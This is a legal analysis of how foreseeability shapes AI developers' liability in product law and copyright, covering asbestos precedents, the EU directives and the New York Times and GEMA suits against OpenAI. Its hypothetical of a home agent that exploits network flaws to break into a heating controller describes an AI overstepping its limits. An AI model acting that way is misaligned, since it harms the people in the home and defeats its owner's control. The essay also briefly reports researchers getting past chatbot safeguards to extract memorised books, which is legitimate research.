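Courts also disagree about how to judge a design. Under the risk-utility test, which the Products Restatement follows, they weigh a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of changing it. Under the older consumer-expectations test, they consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abandoned or restricted the older test. Where it survives, it may help someone who followed a chatbot's advice about table salt, because ordinary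 people expect such advice not to poison them. It is less useful for a danger such as help with making a pathogen, because most users have no expectations about it.

Even a design with known dangers may be lawful if nobody could have built a better one. New Jersey Courts call this the state-of-the-art defence in their model jury instructions. The manufacturer wins if no practical alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's intended function. If there was such an alternative, jurors must still decide whether it was reasonable and whether the product was unsafe without it. An AI developer might use this defence if it knows that users can trick its model into giving harmful answers but cannot fully prevent this. In the asbestos cases, by contrast, "state of the art" referred to what a manufacturer could have known.

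### Comment m and the duty to test

The Institute's comment m to section 2, on foreseeable uses and risks, makes the seller responsible for reasonable testing before marketing and for discovering the risks and precautions that such testing would reveal. Under the comment, "[a] seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal." This is constructive knowledge, and testing is the required inquiry. A company that actually knew of the danger may also face punitive damages.

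Comment m also limits liability to foreseeable risks. The plaintiff has to show that the relevant manufacturing community knew or should have known of the risk. This is seldom an issue for machines, because experts can usually work out the physical dangers. Risks are harder to foresee for drugs, medical devices and chemicals, because the human body may react in ways that nobody could predict. AI models are more like drugs, because developers learn what a model does largely by trying it. But courts can compare a drug company's testing with the sequence of trials that regulators require. AI developers have no equally settled sequence, so it is harder to say what testing is reasonable.

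Failing to test is not a separate ground for liability. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants, Massachusetts's highest court explained that inadequate testing is relevant to whether a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. An earlier Massachusetts case had also required the plaintiff to show that the missing test would have produced useful information.

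With an AI model, proving that a reasonable tester would have found the dangerous behaviour before release depends on elicitation. Once someone has been hurt, the plaintiff's expert knows what behaviour to look for and can keep trying prompts until it appears. That proves the model can behave this way, but not that the tester would have discovered it. A fairer reconstruction would give the expert only the time, tools and clues that a reasonable tester had before release.

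### Asbestos and the knowledge of an expert

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from the 1930s to the late 1960s and developed asbestosis, lung scarring caused by breathing asbestos dust. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. A federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld the verdict against them. It held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge and skill, and so must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its own products, doing more research when the dangers are greater. One expert witness said that "dozens and dozens" of articles on the effects of asbestos had appeared before 1935. The evidence also suggested that none of the companies had ever tested how its products affected insulation workers.

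The court relied on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to about one person in a million. The judges in that case had refused to treat the risk as negligible, because people deciding whether to take the vaccine might care about even a remote chance of death or serious disability. This suggests that an AI developer may have to warn about a grave danger even if it is rare. A warning usually costs much less than a redesign, so a risk too small to justify changing the product may still justify a warning.

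### Liability for risks that nobody could have known

New Jersey's highest court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). The asbestos companies again said that nobody could have known of the danger in time, and the court held that this was no defence to strict liability even if true. It reasoned that companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that trials about what scientists could have discovered decades ago would be expensive and confusing. It added that scientific knowledge depends partly on how much industry spends on safety research, and that making companies pay for unknown hazards would encourage them to spend more.

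The argument about research applies well to AI, because the companies that build the models also do much of the work on testing them. If developers were liable only for dangers already in the literature, an industry could limit its liability by doing little research. But comment m already addresses much of this problem by requiring a company to do reasonable testing even if nobody else has. *Beshada* adds liability for dangers that reasonable testing would have missed. Extra research might find some of those, but the company would be liable for the rest whatever it did.

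The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), in which a woman sued a drug's maker because her teeth had turned grey after she took the antibiotic as a small child. The court held that the duty to warn depended on what the company knew or should have known when it sold the drug, and it limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it made the company prove that the information had not been available, because the company was better placed to know. Putting the burden of proof on the company favors plaintiffs more than comment m does, and it could decide an AI case in which neither side can show convincingly what a test would have found.

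Other states were divided. Belloni, in *In re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases*, described the dispute as whether the law conclusively presumes that a manufacturer knows its product's dangers or allows it to present evidence of the state of the art. In a later California case, Carl Anderson, who had worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, blamed asbestos for his lung disease. The trial judge followed Hawaii decisions that made state-of-the-art evidence irrelevant. The judge then barred Anderson from arguing failure to warn, because the companies could no longer present their main defence to that claim.

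In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*, Panelli (1991) wrote for California's Supreme Court that manufacturers may show a risk was neither known nor knowable when they sold the product, because otherwise a manufacturer would become "the virtual insurer of its product's safe use". Panelli also cited the court's reasoning in an earlier prescription drug case that companies would develop fewer new products if later scientific advances could add to their liability.

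The California court said its rule still differed from negligence. A company that reasonably decided a known risk was too small to mention would have a defence to negligence, but not to strict liability for failing to warn. A developer that found a rare behaviour in testing and left it out of its warnings could therefore be liable in California even if many careful companies would have done the same. Jurors may treat the two claims differently even where the law barely distinguishes them. In *Borel*, the jury found two manufacturers not negligent in failing to warn but strictly liable for the same failure, and the appeals court let the verdict stand, though it called it puzzling.

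In *Vassallo*, Massachusetts's highest court abandoned the state's presumption that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product. The court reasoned that the law should encourage conduct that people are capable of, and that nobody can warn of a danger they cannot discover. The change did not help the defendant, an implant maker, because the jury had also found it negligent. Under the new rule, manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge and are responsible for what reasonable testing would have found. They must also warn at least their purchasers of risks discovered after the sale. The court counted only four states, including Massachusetts, that had still been judging warnings with hindsight.

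The Massachusetts rule did not settle how specifically to describe a risk. The law firm Nutter reports on a town's suit against Monsanto over caulk containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. A federal appeals court ruled for Monsanto because it was not reasonably foreseeable in 1969 that enough PCBs would evaporate from caulk to require a clean-up to protect health. The town would have had a better chance if the court had described the risk more broadly, as harm from exposure to PCBs. An AI developer could similarly argue that it knew its model was good at programming, but not that the model would break into a customer's other devices.

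### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

Foreseeability plays a different role in European product liability law. Under a 1985 directive, a producer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. The producer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. The directive allowed member states to leave it out, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products.

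The United Kingdom, then a member state, worded the defence more generously. Its statute protected a producer if makers of similar products could not be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, and took the country to the European Court of Justice. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute wrongly. But it also explained that the law presumes a producer has the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of industry practice, provided that the knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example that a European producer could not fairly be blamed for missing research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal that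 did not circulate elsewhere.

Much AI safety research is free online in English, so developers would struggle to argue that it is inaccessible. They could more easily argue this about a rival's unpublished test results, however advanced.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients sued in an English court after catching hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers had known that some blood carried the infection but had no way to screen each bag. The court rejected this as a defence because the general risk was already known. By analogy, a developer that knows its models occasionally behave dangerously could not defend itself by saying it was unable to predict when they would do so. The developer would reply that the blood suppliers knew of a particular disease, whereas "dangerous behaviour" covers many different defects, some of which nobody has discovered.

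### What changes with the new directive

The European Union's new directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which also appears in the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old directive still applies, but only to products from before that date, so a product launched on 9 December would have come under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

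Member states must have their own laws in force by 9 December, and injured people will sue under those laws. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

Software is a product under the new rules, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) name AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's answer about bromide is only information. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. The recitals give media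 files and e-books as examples of information, and the software behind a chatbot is not much like either.

People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, so the man whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship would have to rely on other law.

Courts must consider the foreseeable uses of a product, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The European Union's examples are a machine operator losing concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot exclude its liability by contract. OpenAI's service terms about medical use would therefore give it little protection.

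The law is less clear on criminal misuse. The recitals describe foreseeable use partly in terms of lawful behaviour, which would help a developer if a criminal used its model to plan an attack. But if the product is defective, another person's part in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The dispute would then be about whether weak safeguards against criminals made the model defective.

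The new rules also cover products that change after sale. A product remains within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. During that time the manufacturer is liable for defects caused by the product's software, including updates and machine learning, or by a lack of updates needed for safety. A substantially changed product legally counts as a new one. Where safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the original risk assessment and it affects the hazard. A company that substantially changes another developer's model outside that developer's control, and then supplies the result, becomes the manufacturer of the changed model.

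Claimants will also find it easier to get evidence, because anyone who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. An AI developer could have to disclose its evaluation results, and the court may require it to present them in an understandable form. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The malfunction presumption resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, which presumes carelessness instead of a defect.

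Courts must also help claimants who face excessive technical difficulty despite the disclosure. They need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The European Union gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The development-risk defence remains, with the same test of the most advanced accessible knowledge. Yet under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This conflicts with the defence if the unexpected behaviour was also undiscoverable. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but do not override its articles, so they cannot remove the defence for AI. How much protection the defence gives depends on how broadly the defect is described. It is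 almost useless to developers if the defect is a model's general tendency to do dangerous and unexpected things, because they already know about that tendency. If the defect is instead one particular ability, a developer may still be able to prove that nobody could have found it.

European Union countries can also remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. A country could therefore try to make developers of certain AI systems liable even for undiscoverable defects.

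### One missed test under both systems

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does chores on home computers. When something blocks a task, the agent can find and exploit security flaws in other devices on the home network to get past it. The company tested the agent's programming but never gave it a blocked task in a simulated network. Six months before the release, researchers had published a method for running such a test, which takes a week and would have revealed the ability. A customer asks the agent to reduce the electricity bill. The agent breaks into a locked heating controller and turns off the heat, and the customer's elderly father develops hypothermia.

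In an American court that follows comment m and treats the agent as a product, the father would argue that reasonable testing included the published method, though publication alone does not prove this. The jury could consider how much work the test took, how reliable it was and whether other developers used it. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) found that courts rarely treat compliance or non-compliance with a technical standard as decisive. A week's work seems modest for software that can reach other devices in people's homes. If the jury agreed with the father, the law would treat the company as if it had known about the break-ins. He would still need to prove that a reasonable alternative design, such as requiring the customer's approval before the agent contacts another device, would have prevented his injury. The company might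 answer that the test would have shown break-ins but not a risk of hypothermia, and a court that described risks as narrowly as in the Monsanto case might accept this.

Under the new European rules, the father would have to prove that the agent was defective and caused his injury, but not that the company should have run the test. The public can surely expect a household assistant not to break into the heating system. The company could raise the development-risk defence, but the defence would fail because an accessible test would have revealed the defect. It would not matter that the test was expensive or that no competitor used it.

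Now suppose the researchers published their method a month after the release. Section 2 of the Products Restatement concerns the product at the time of sale, so the father could not rely on the publication alone. He could argue that a competent tester would have devised a similar method before the release. The short interval helps him a little, since the researchers were probably already working on the method by then. But the method may have taken specialists months to develop. If that argument failed, he might still have a claim for failure to warn after the sale, if he was injured late enough for the company to have learned of the method and warned its customers. For copies sold after publication, the method would count as part of what was known at the time of sale.

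In Europe, the result could depend on the date of the injury. The company can still update the agent, so the agent remains within its control. To use the defence, the company must prove that the defect was undiscoverable when it placed the agent on the market "or during the period" of its control. The company would say that "or" lets it choose the release date. The father would cite the recital on the defence, which refers only to the period of control. If he was injured three months after release, his reading would defeat the defence, because the method had been available for two months and the company could have sent out a fix. If he was injured in the second week, the company has a much better argument, because the method appeared too late to prevent the injury, even though the agent was still within the company's control at that point.

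## Copyright and output that nobody chose

Copyright law has no counterpart to the development-risk defence for a company whose model reproduces a protected song lyric. A person who makes an unauthorised copy can infringe copyright without knowing it or being able to find out. Foreseeability matters more in disputes over who owns a model's output, because some scholars would treat a person as the author of a program's output only if they could have foreseen its content. A developer might therefore have no claim to a song because nobody could have predicted it, but still be liable when the same model unexpectedly reproduces someone else's song.

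### Who owns output that nobody foresaw

US copyright law protects only works that have an author. Courts have usually assumed that anyone who made creative choices while producing a work put something creative into it, which is reasonable for a novelist. *Emergent Works* (Boyden, 2016) considers programs that compose background music or write simple news stories, where that assumption can fail. Such a program may add creative elements that came from neither its programmer nor its user, and Boyden calls works made up largely of these elements "emergent works". The term "emergent output" is slightly broader and covers any output containing content that neither the developer nor the user specifically chose or expected.

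Boyden begins with two easy cases. Someone who plays a song for the first time on a computer cannot predict what they will hear, but the composer could, and the composer is the author. The programmer of a word processor cannot predict what people will type with it, but the people typing can. In both cases, the person who can predict the content is also the one whose meaning it conveys. Boyden therefore suggests that a person should count as the author if they could predict the content "with reasonable specificity" before anyone saw it.

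This test is modeled on negligence. A jury would consider whether a reasonable person, knowing what the claimant knew, would have tried to convey that meaning through the program. The claimant would bear the burden of proof, since only the claimant knows what they meant to convey.

A simpler rule would give the copyright to whoever ran the program. Boyden objects that this makes ownership depend on who presses a button. One company might run a music generator on its own server and send customers the songs, while another sells customers the same generator to run at home. Under that rule, only the first company would own any songs.

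Courts have decided copyright cases about works that their makers only partly controlled. In the early 1980s, companies that had copied arcade games argued that the original developers were not the authors of what appeared on the screen, because players changed it by moving their ships. The courts disagreed, since the same sights and sounds appeared every time someone played. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), by contrast, an artist who had planted beds of wildflowers in a park could not claim copyright in them. The court thought that most of what a visitor experiences in a garden comes from nature rather than the gardener's mind.

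"Reasonable specificity" leaves open how generally to describe the output. The developer of a music generator may well foresee a cheerful piano piece, but not its melody. Copyright does not protect the idea of a cheerful piano piece, so the developer would need to have foreseen something close to the actual notes. Negligence law usually requires far less, since a defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact injury. Boyden sees little harm in leaving emergent works without an owner, because the programmer already owns the copyright in the program and can restrict its use by contract, and people need no extra incentive to produce works when doing so takes only the press of a button.

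Ginsburg and Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines*, base authorship on conception and execution instead. Conception means a detailed creative plan, and execution means turning that plan into something concrete, personally or through someone who follows instructions. In their example, Saint-Exupéry's Little Prince tells a pilot to draw him a sheep, but he is not the author of the drawing because he supplied only a general idea. He might have shared authorship if he had described the sheep's shape, fleece and expression in detail. By the same reasoning, a program's designer or user may have contributed enough to be an author of its output, but sometimes neither has, and the output has no author.

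Prediction and planning usually go together, but not always. An astronomer can predict an eclipse exactly without creating anything. Boyden's test excludes the astronomer only because it also requires an intention to convey something. Artists, on the other hand, often plan to use chance. Some scholars, including law professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh, compare authorship with proximate cause, because in both a court picks the legally important cause from many contributing ones. On this view, a painter who carelessly leaves a window open is not the author of the pattern made when the wind knocks over some paint. A painter who sets up the cans and opens the window for that purpose may be, even though the exact pattern is just as unpredictable. Foresight then matters mainly when it is missing altogether, because a person who expected no picture at all can hardly have expressed anything in it.

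The US Copyright Office took a similar position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (2025), concluding that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. The Office asked an image generator for a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The system determined the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand that was not in the prompt. The Office said the issue is how much a person controls the work, not how predictable the result is. It therefore rejected a comparison between prompting and the work of Jackson Pollock, who could not predict where every drop of paint would land but chose the colours and layers and applied the paint himself. Users can still own what they contribute, such as their own drawing that remains visible in the output, or a creative arrangement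 of generated images.

Jason Allen's dispute with the Office shows how the same evidence can support either side. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and said it had taken at least 624 prompts. The Office refused to register the picture because he would not disclaim the parts that Midjourney had generated. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a suit filed in Colorado in 2024, Allen argued that the picture expressed a human creative vision and that Midjourney was a tool for realising it. The number of prompts suggests both that he had a definite picture in mind and that he could not tell what any one prompt would produce. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an appeals court held that a machine cannot be an author, but it did not need to decide how much a person must contribute because the applicant had named a machine as the only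 author.

### Why a copier need not have foreseen the copy

A person can be liable for direct infringement, which means doing the copying oneself, without intending or expecting to infringe. In 1976 a federal court found that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit. The judge did not think Harrison had copied it deliberately, but Harrison had known the earlier song and had reproduced its tune subconsciously, which was enough. If Harrison had never heard it, there would have been no infringement, because copyright does not stop two people from independently writing the same thing.

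Knowledge does affect the damages. Under US law, a court can award a sum for each infringed work, usually between $750 and $30,000, instead of measuring the owner's loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer was unaware of infringing and had no reason to believe otherwise, which is a form of the "knew or should have known" standard. A developer that could not have expected its model to reproduce a work might therefore pay less, but it would still be liable.

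The plaintiff must also show that the defendant made the copy. Boyden traces this volitional-conduct rule to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which an internet company's computers automatically copied material that a subscriber had posted. The court held that the company had not directly infringed. Boyden describes the rule as requiring a conscious act, but in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) another court treated it mainly as a causation requirement. On that reading, the defendant must have caused the copying directly, whether or not it foresaw the particular copy.

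In New York, the leading case on this rule is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). A cable company let customers record television programmes on its central computers, and the court held that the customers, not the company, made the recordings, because they chose the programmes and pressed the button. A chatbot's developer could make the same argument, because a chatbot produces nothing until a user types something. But the cable customers chose the particular programme that the system recorded, while a chatbot user who asks for help with a school essay and receives a paragraph from a newspaper has not chosen the article. The less the user expected the protected text, the harder it is to say that the user copied it, and the stronger the case against the developer.

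### When a company is liable for copying by its users

If the user made the copy, the copyright owner can still try to hold the company liable for helping, which is called contributory liability. The U.S. Supreme Court sharply narrowed this liability in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent of Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to illegal copying. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

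All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Thomas also repeated the Court's observation, from a 1984 case about video recorders, that no copyright precedent made a seller liable merely for constructive knowledge of what customers might do. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

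Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to the limit. She would have let courts also apply the general law on aiding wrongdoing, under which they can sometimes infer intent when a person is substantially certain of the consequences and goes ahead anyway. That law would still require fairly specific knowledge. She pointed to a 2025 case in which the Court accepted that gun makers knew some dealers sold their guns illegally, but held that this general knowledge did not make the makers accomplices.

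These rules differ greatly from negligence law, under which a company can be at fault for failing to guard against other people's foreseeable misconduct. A general-purpose chatbot has substantial lawful uses, and a developer does not encourage infringement if it forbids it and filters the chatbot's outputs. A developer could therefore be nearly certain that some users will extract protected text and still not be contributorily liable.

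The owner might instead claim vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop, whether or not it knows about the infringement. The music companies lost this claim on appeal because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' copying. A developer that charges every user the same subscription could make the same argument.

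### Unusual prompts in the *New York Times* case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used prompts that broke the terms of service, some of which contained long extracts from the articles. It said that ordinary people do not use ChatGPT this way, and called the reproduction of training text a rare bug.

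In April 2025 the trial judge, Sidney Stein, allowed a claim over copying by users to proceed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he relied on the publishers' many examples and on "widely publicized" instances of infringement by users. Such publicity is evidence of what OpenAI knew, but since *Cox*, decided almost a year after Stein's ruling, knowledge alone no longer establishes contributory liability. The publishers have a stronger case if they can show that OpenAI itself made the copies.

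OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Stein in September 2026 to decide central issues without a trial. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the publishers count 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counts 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on its count again in an October brief, which also defended training on articles as transformative. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

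OpenAI's figure comes to one reproduction in about 830,000 chats. Even at that rate, if 500 million people each had one chat a week, there would be about 600 reproductions a week, so the figure does little to show that reproduction was unforeseeable. It is better evidence on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying. Courts applying that doctrine consider whether the copying harms the market for the original, and very few people can be using ChatGPT to read newspaper articles for free if it reproduces them so rarely.

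The figure also depends on what one counts and on the date of the chats. A search for verbatim text may miss close paraphrases. Most chats have nothing to do with the news, so the rate among people asking about a particular article could be much higher. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block such reproductions. If the filter works, those logs should contain more reproductions than later ones.

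### Simple prompts in the Munich case

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on them. GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and typed short questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were and whether the chatbot could also give the first verse. Some of these tests used a customised chatbot described as an expert that could reproduce lyrics correctly. A Munich regional court (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) (the title refers to unlawful reproduction through memorisation).

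OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how easily a user can do this, it submitted a riddle with thirteen small tasks, each with a one-word answer. The answers formed a sentence that included lines from two of the songs. The judges agreed that a user can provoke an output, and said that responsibility could then pass to the user. But GEMA's questions did not contain the lyrics, and unlike the riddle, they did not steer the chatbot towards them word by word. The judges also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex.

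The judges held OpenAI responsible for the copies in its chatbot's answers because it had chosen the training data, designed the models and carried out the training. They rejected a comparison with online recording services, where the user counts as the person making the copy, because OpenAI's models supplied the content themselves. OpenAI also argued that no fixed text was available to the user, since a model picks its words partly at random. The judges answered that it was enough that users could call up the lyrics, even with some variations.

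The judges considered foreseeability only when they turned to fault. Under German law, an order to stop infringing does not require fault, but damages do. A company that is not at fault may also be able to pay compensation instead of obeying such an order. The judges found OpenAI at least negligent, because it had known since 2021 that its models could memorise training data. That year, Carlini and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which reported recovering more than 600 verbatim samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company had confirmed that the samples came from its training data. In 2023, another group told OpenAI before publication that it had extracted training data from a later model.

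The judges described the risk broadly. The early study showed that OpenAI's models could memorise text, not that GPT-4 would memorise these nine songs. OpenAI might have had a stronger defence if the judges had required knowledge about particular works, or at least about song lyrics. But under the strict standard of care in German copyright law, anyone who uses a protected work must check carefully that they have the right to use it. The judges also did not accept as an excuse that the law was unsettled.

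The Munich judges also refused to treat technical difficulty as a defence. German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that this exception covers copies made in preparing the training material but not those made by training itself. The judges reasoned that if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. In product liability, the same difficulty would help a developer who raised a state-of-the-art defence. The ruling is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

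### What researchers have recovered from models

The New York and Munich cases both involve memorisation, extraction and regurgitation, which people often confuse. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorised a training text if somebody could reconstruct from the model a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that text. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy. Regurgitation occurs when the model produces one, whatever the user intended. A model can therefore contain a whole book that no ordinary user ever sees.

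Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured memorisation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate how likely it is to produce a given text. The researchers divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave a model the first half of a passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half. If q₁ to q₅₀ are the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens, each given those before it, the probability of the whole continuation is

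q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

One of the study's measures was the share of a book covered by passages for which this product exceeded 50%. That standard is demanding because, if all 50 tokens had the same probability, each would need about 98.6% (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5). At 90% per token, the whole continuation would appear only about once in 200 attempts.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much less of most other books, including 0.13% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. One likely reason is that popular books are quoted all over the internet, so the same passages appear many times in the training data.

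Commercial models are harder to study, because outsiders cannot see the probabilities and companies add safeguards against reproducing protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in 2025 and published the results in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They counted only long passages that matched a book nearly word for word, and then calculated how much of the book these covered. For the first Harry Potter book, they reported:

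| Model | Share of the book recovered | Researchers had to get past safeguards first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure may reflect strong safeguards and does not show that it had memorised little. All four models have since been superseded.

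These results do not contradict OpenAI's count of 24 reproductions in 20 million chats, because the researchers were trying to extract a famous book and few users try anything similar. In tests for dangerous abilities, too, a determined tester may bring out something that ordinary use almost never does. But a developer can investigate memorisation more easily than most dangers, because it can compare a model's output with the training text. A developer would now struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a large model to memorise a very popular book, though the argument is more plausible for an obscure one.

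### Whether memorisation is itself infringement

Developers object that a model is not a collection of copies. OpenAI told the Munich court that the billions of numbers adjusted in training reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), an English judge held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store or reproduce them. The Munich judges thought the form of storage was irrelevant. An MP3 file discards much of the original recording and is still a copy, and a song's lyrics need not be stored in one identifiable part of the model.

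The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the English judge found that the model before her did not contain the works, while the Munich judges had seen a chatbot reproduce the lyrics. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, whether a model contains a copy must be decided on the evidence for each work, so Llama 3.1 70B could contain a copy of much of *Harry Potter* without containing one of *Sandman Slim*.

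Even if a memorised text is a copy, it may be a lawful one. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a group of authors sued over the training of Llama models. The judge noted that nobody had got a model to produce more than about 50 words of any of their books, and ruled for Meta on fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), another California judge found that training was fair use, while assuming for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books. The plaintiffs in that case had not complained that any infringing text reached users. The US government has urged a similar distinction in the *New York Times* litigation, where it wants courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

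This is a good argument for keeping the two apart, but it leaves regurgitation open to copyright claims. A fair-use ruling about training would not automatically cover a chatbot that gives a user most of a novel, because that output could replace a sale. Safeguards also matter more under the American approach, because a filter that works may keep a memorised copy from ever harming the author. Under the Munich ruling, a model infringes because of what it contains, so filtering its answers cannot cure the infringement.

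### Uses that the author could not have foreseen

Balganesh would give foreseeability a much larger role, but would consider what the copyright owner could foresee. *Foreseeability and Copyright Incentives* (2009) starts from the usual American justification for copyright, that it encourages people to create by letting them profit from their work. A use can encourage an author only if the author could have anticipated it. Balganesh therefore proposes that an owner should have to show that the defendant's use was reasonably foreseeable when the author created the work, and should have no claim otherwise.

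When Reinhard Mey, one of the songwriters in the Munich case, released "Über den Wolken" in 1974, he could not have foreseen that companies would train language models on it, but he could easily have foreseen that someone would distribute the lyrics without paying. Whether Balganesh's limit would protect a developer therefore depends on how one describes the use. It would help most against claims over training alone and least against claims over regurgitation, where a new method produces an ordinary copy.

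US copyright law contains no such limit, and there are reasons to hesitate before adding one. Two similar songs could receive different protection because their authors wrote them twenty years apart. The benefit to developers would also shrink over time, since anyone writing today can foresee AI training. Almost any use would be foreseeable if described broadly enough, while a narrow description would leave authors with few rights against new technology.

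The Munich judges rejected OpenAI's argument that people who put lyrics online without restrictions consented to their use. German law recognises such consent for uses that an owner must ordinarily expect, and the judges held that training a model was not one of them. The songwriters could not have agreed to a use they did not expect, so its unexpectedness helped them, whereas under Balganesh's proposal it would have counted against them.

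### Why unpredictability defeats ownership but does not excuse copying

A developer can fairly be liable for an output that it is too remote to own, because an author has to contribute something creative, whereas an infringer only has to cause a copy of what someone else created. A printer who reproduces a poem, for example, causes a copy without contributing anything creative. Boyden's test also gives a sensible answer here, since the person who could have predicted the words of "Bochum", another of the songs in the Munich case, was Herbert Grönemeyer, who wrote them.

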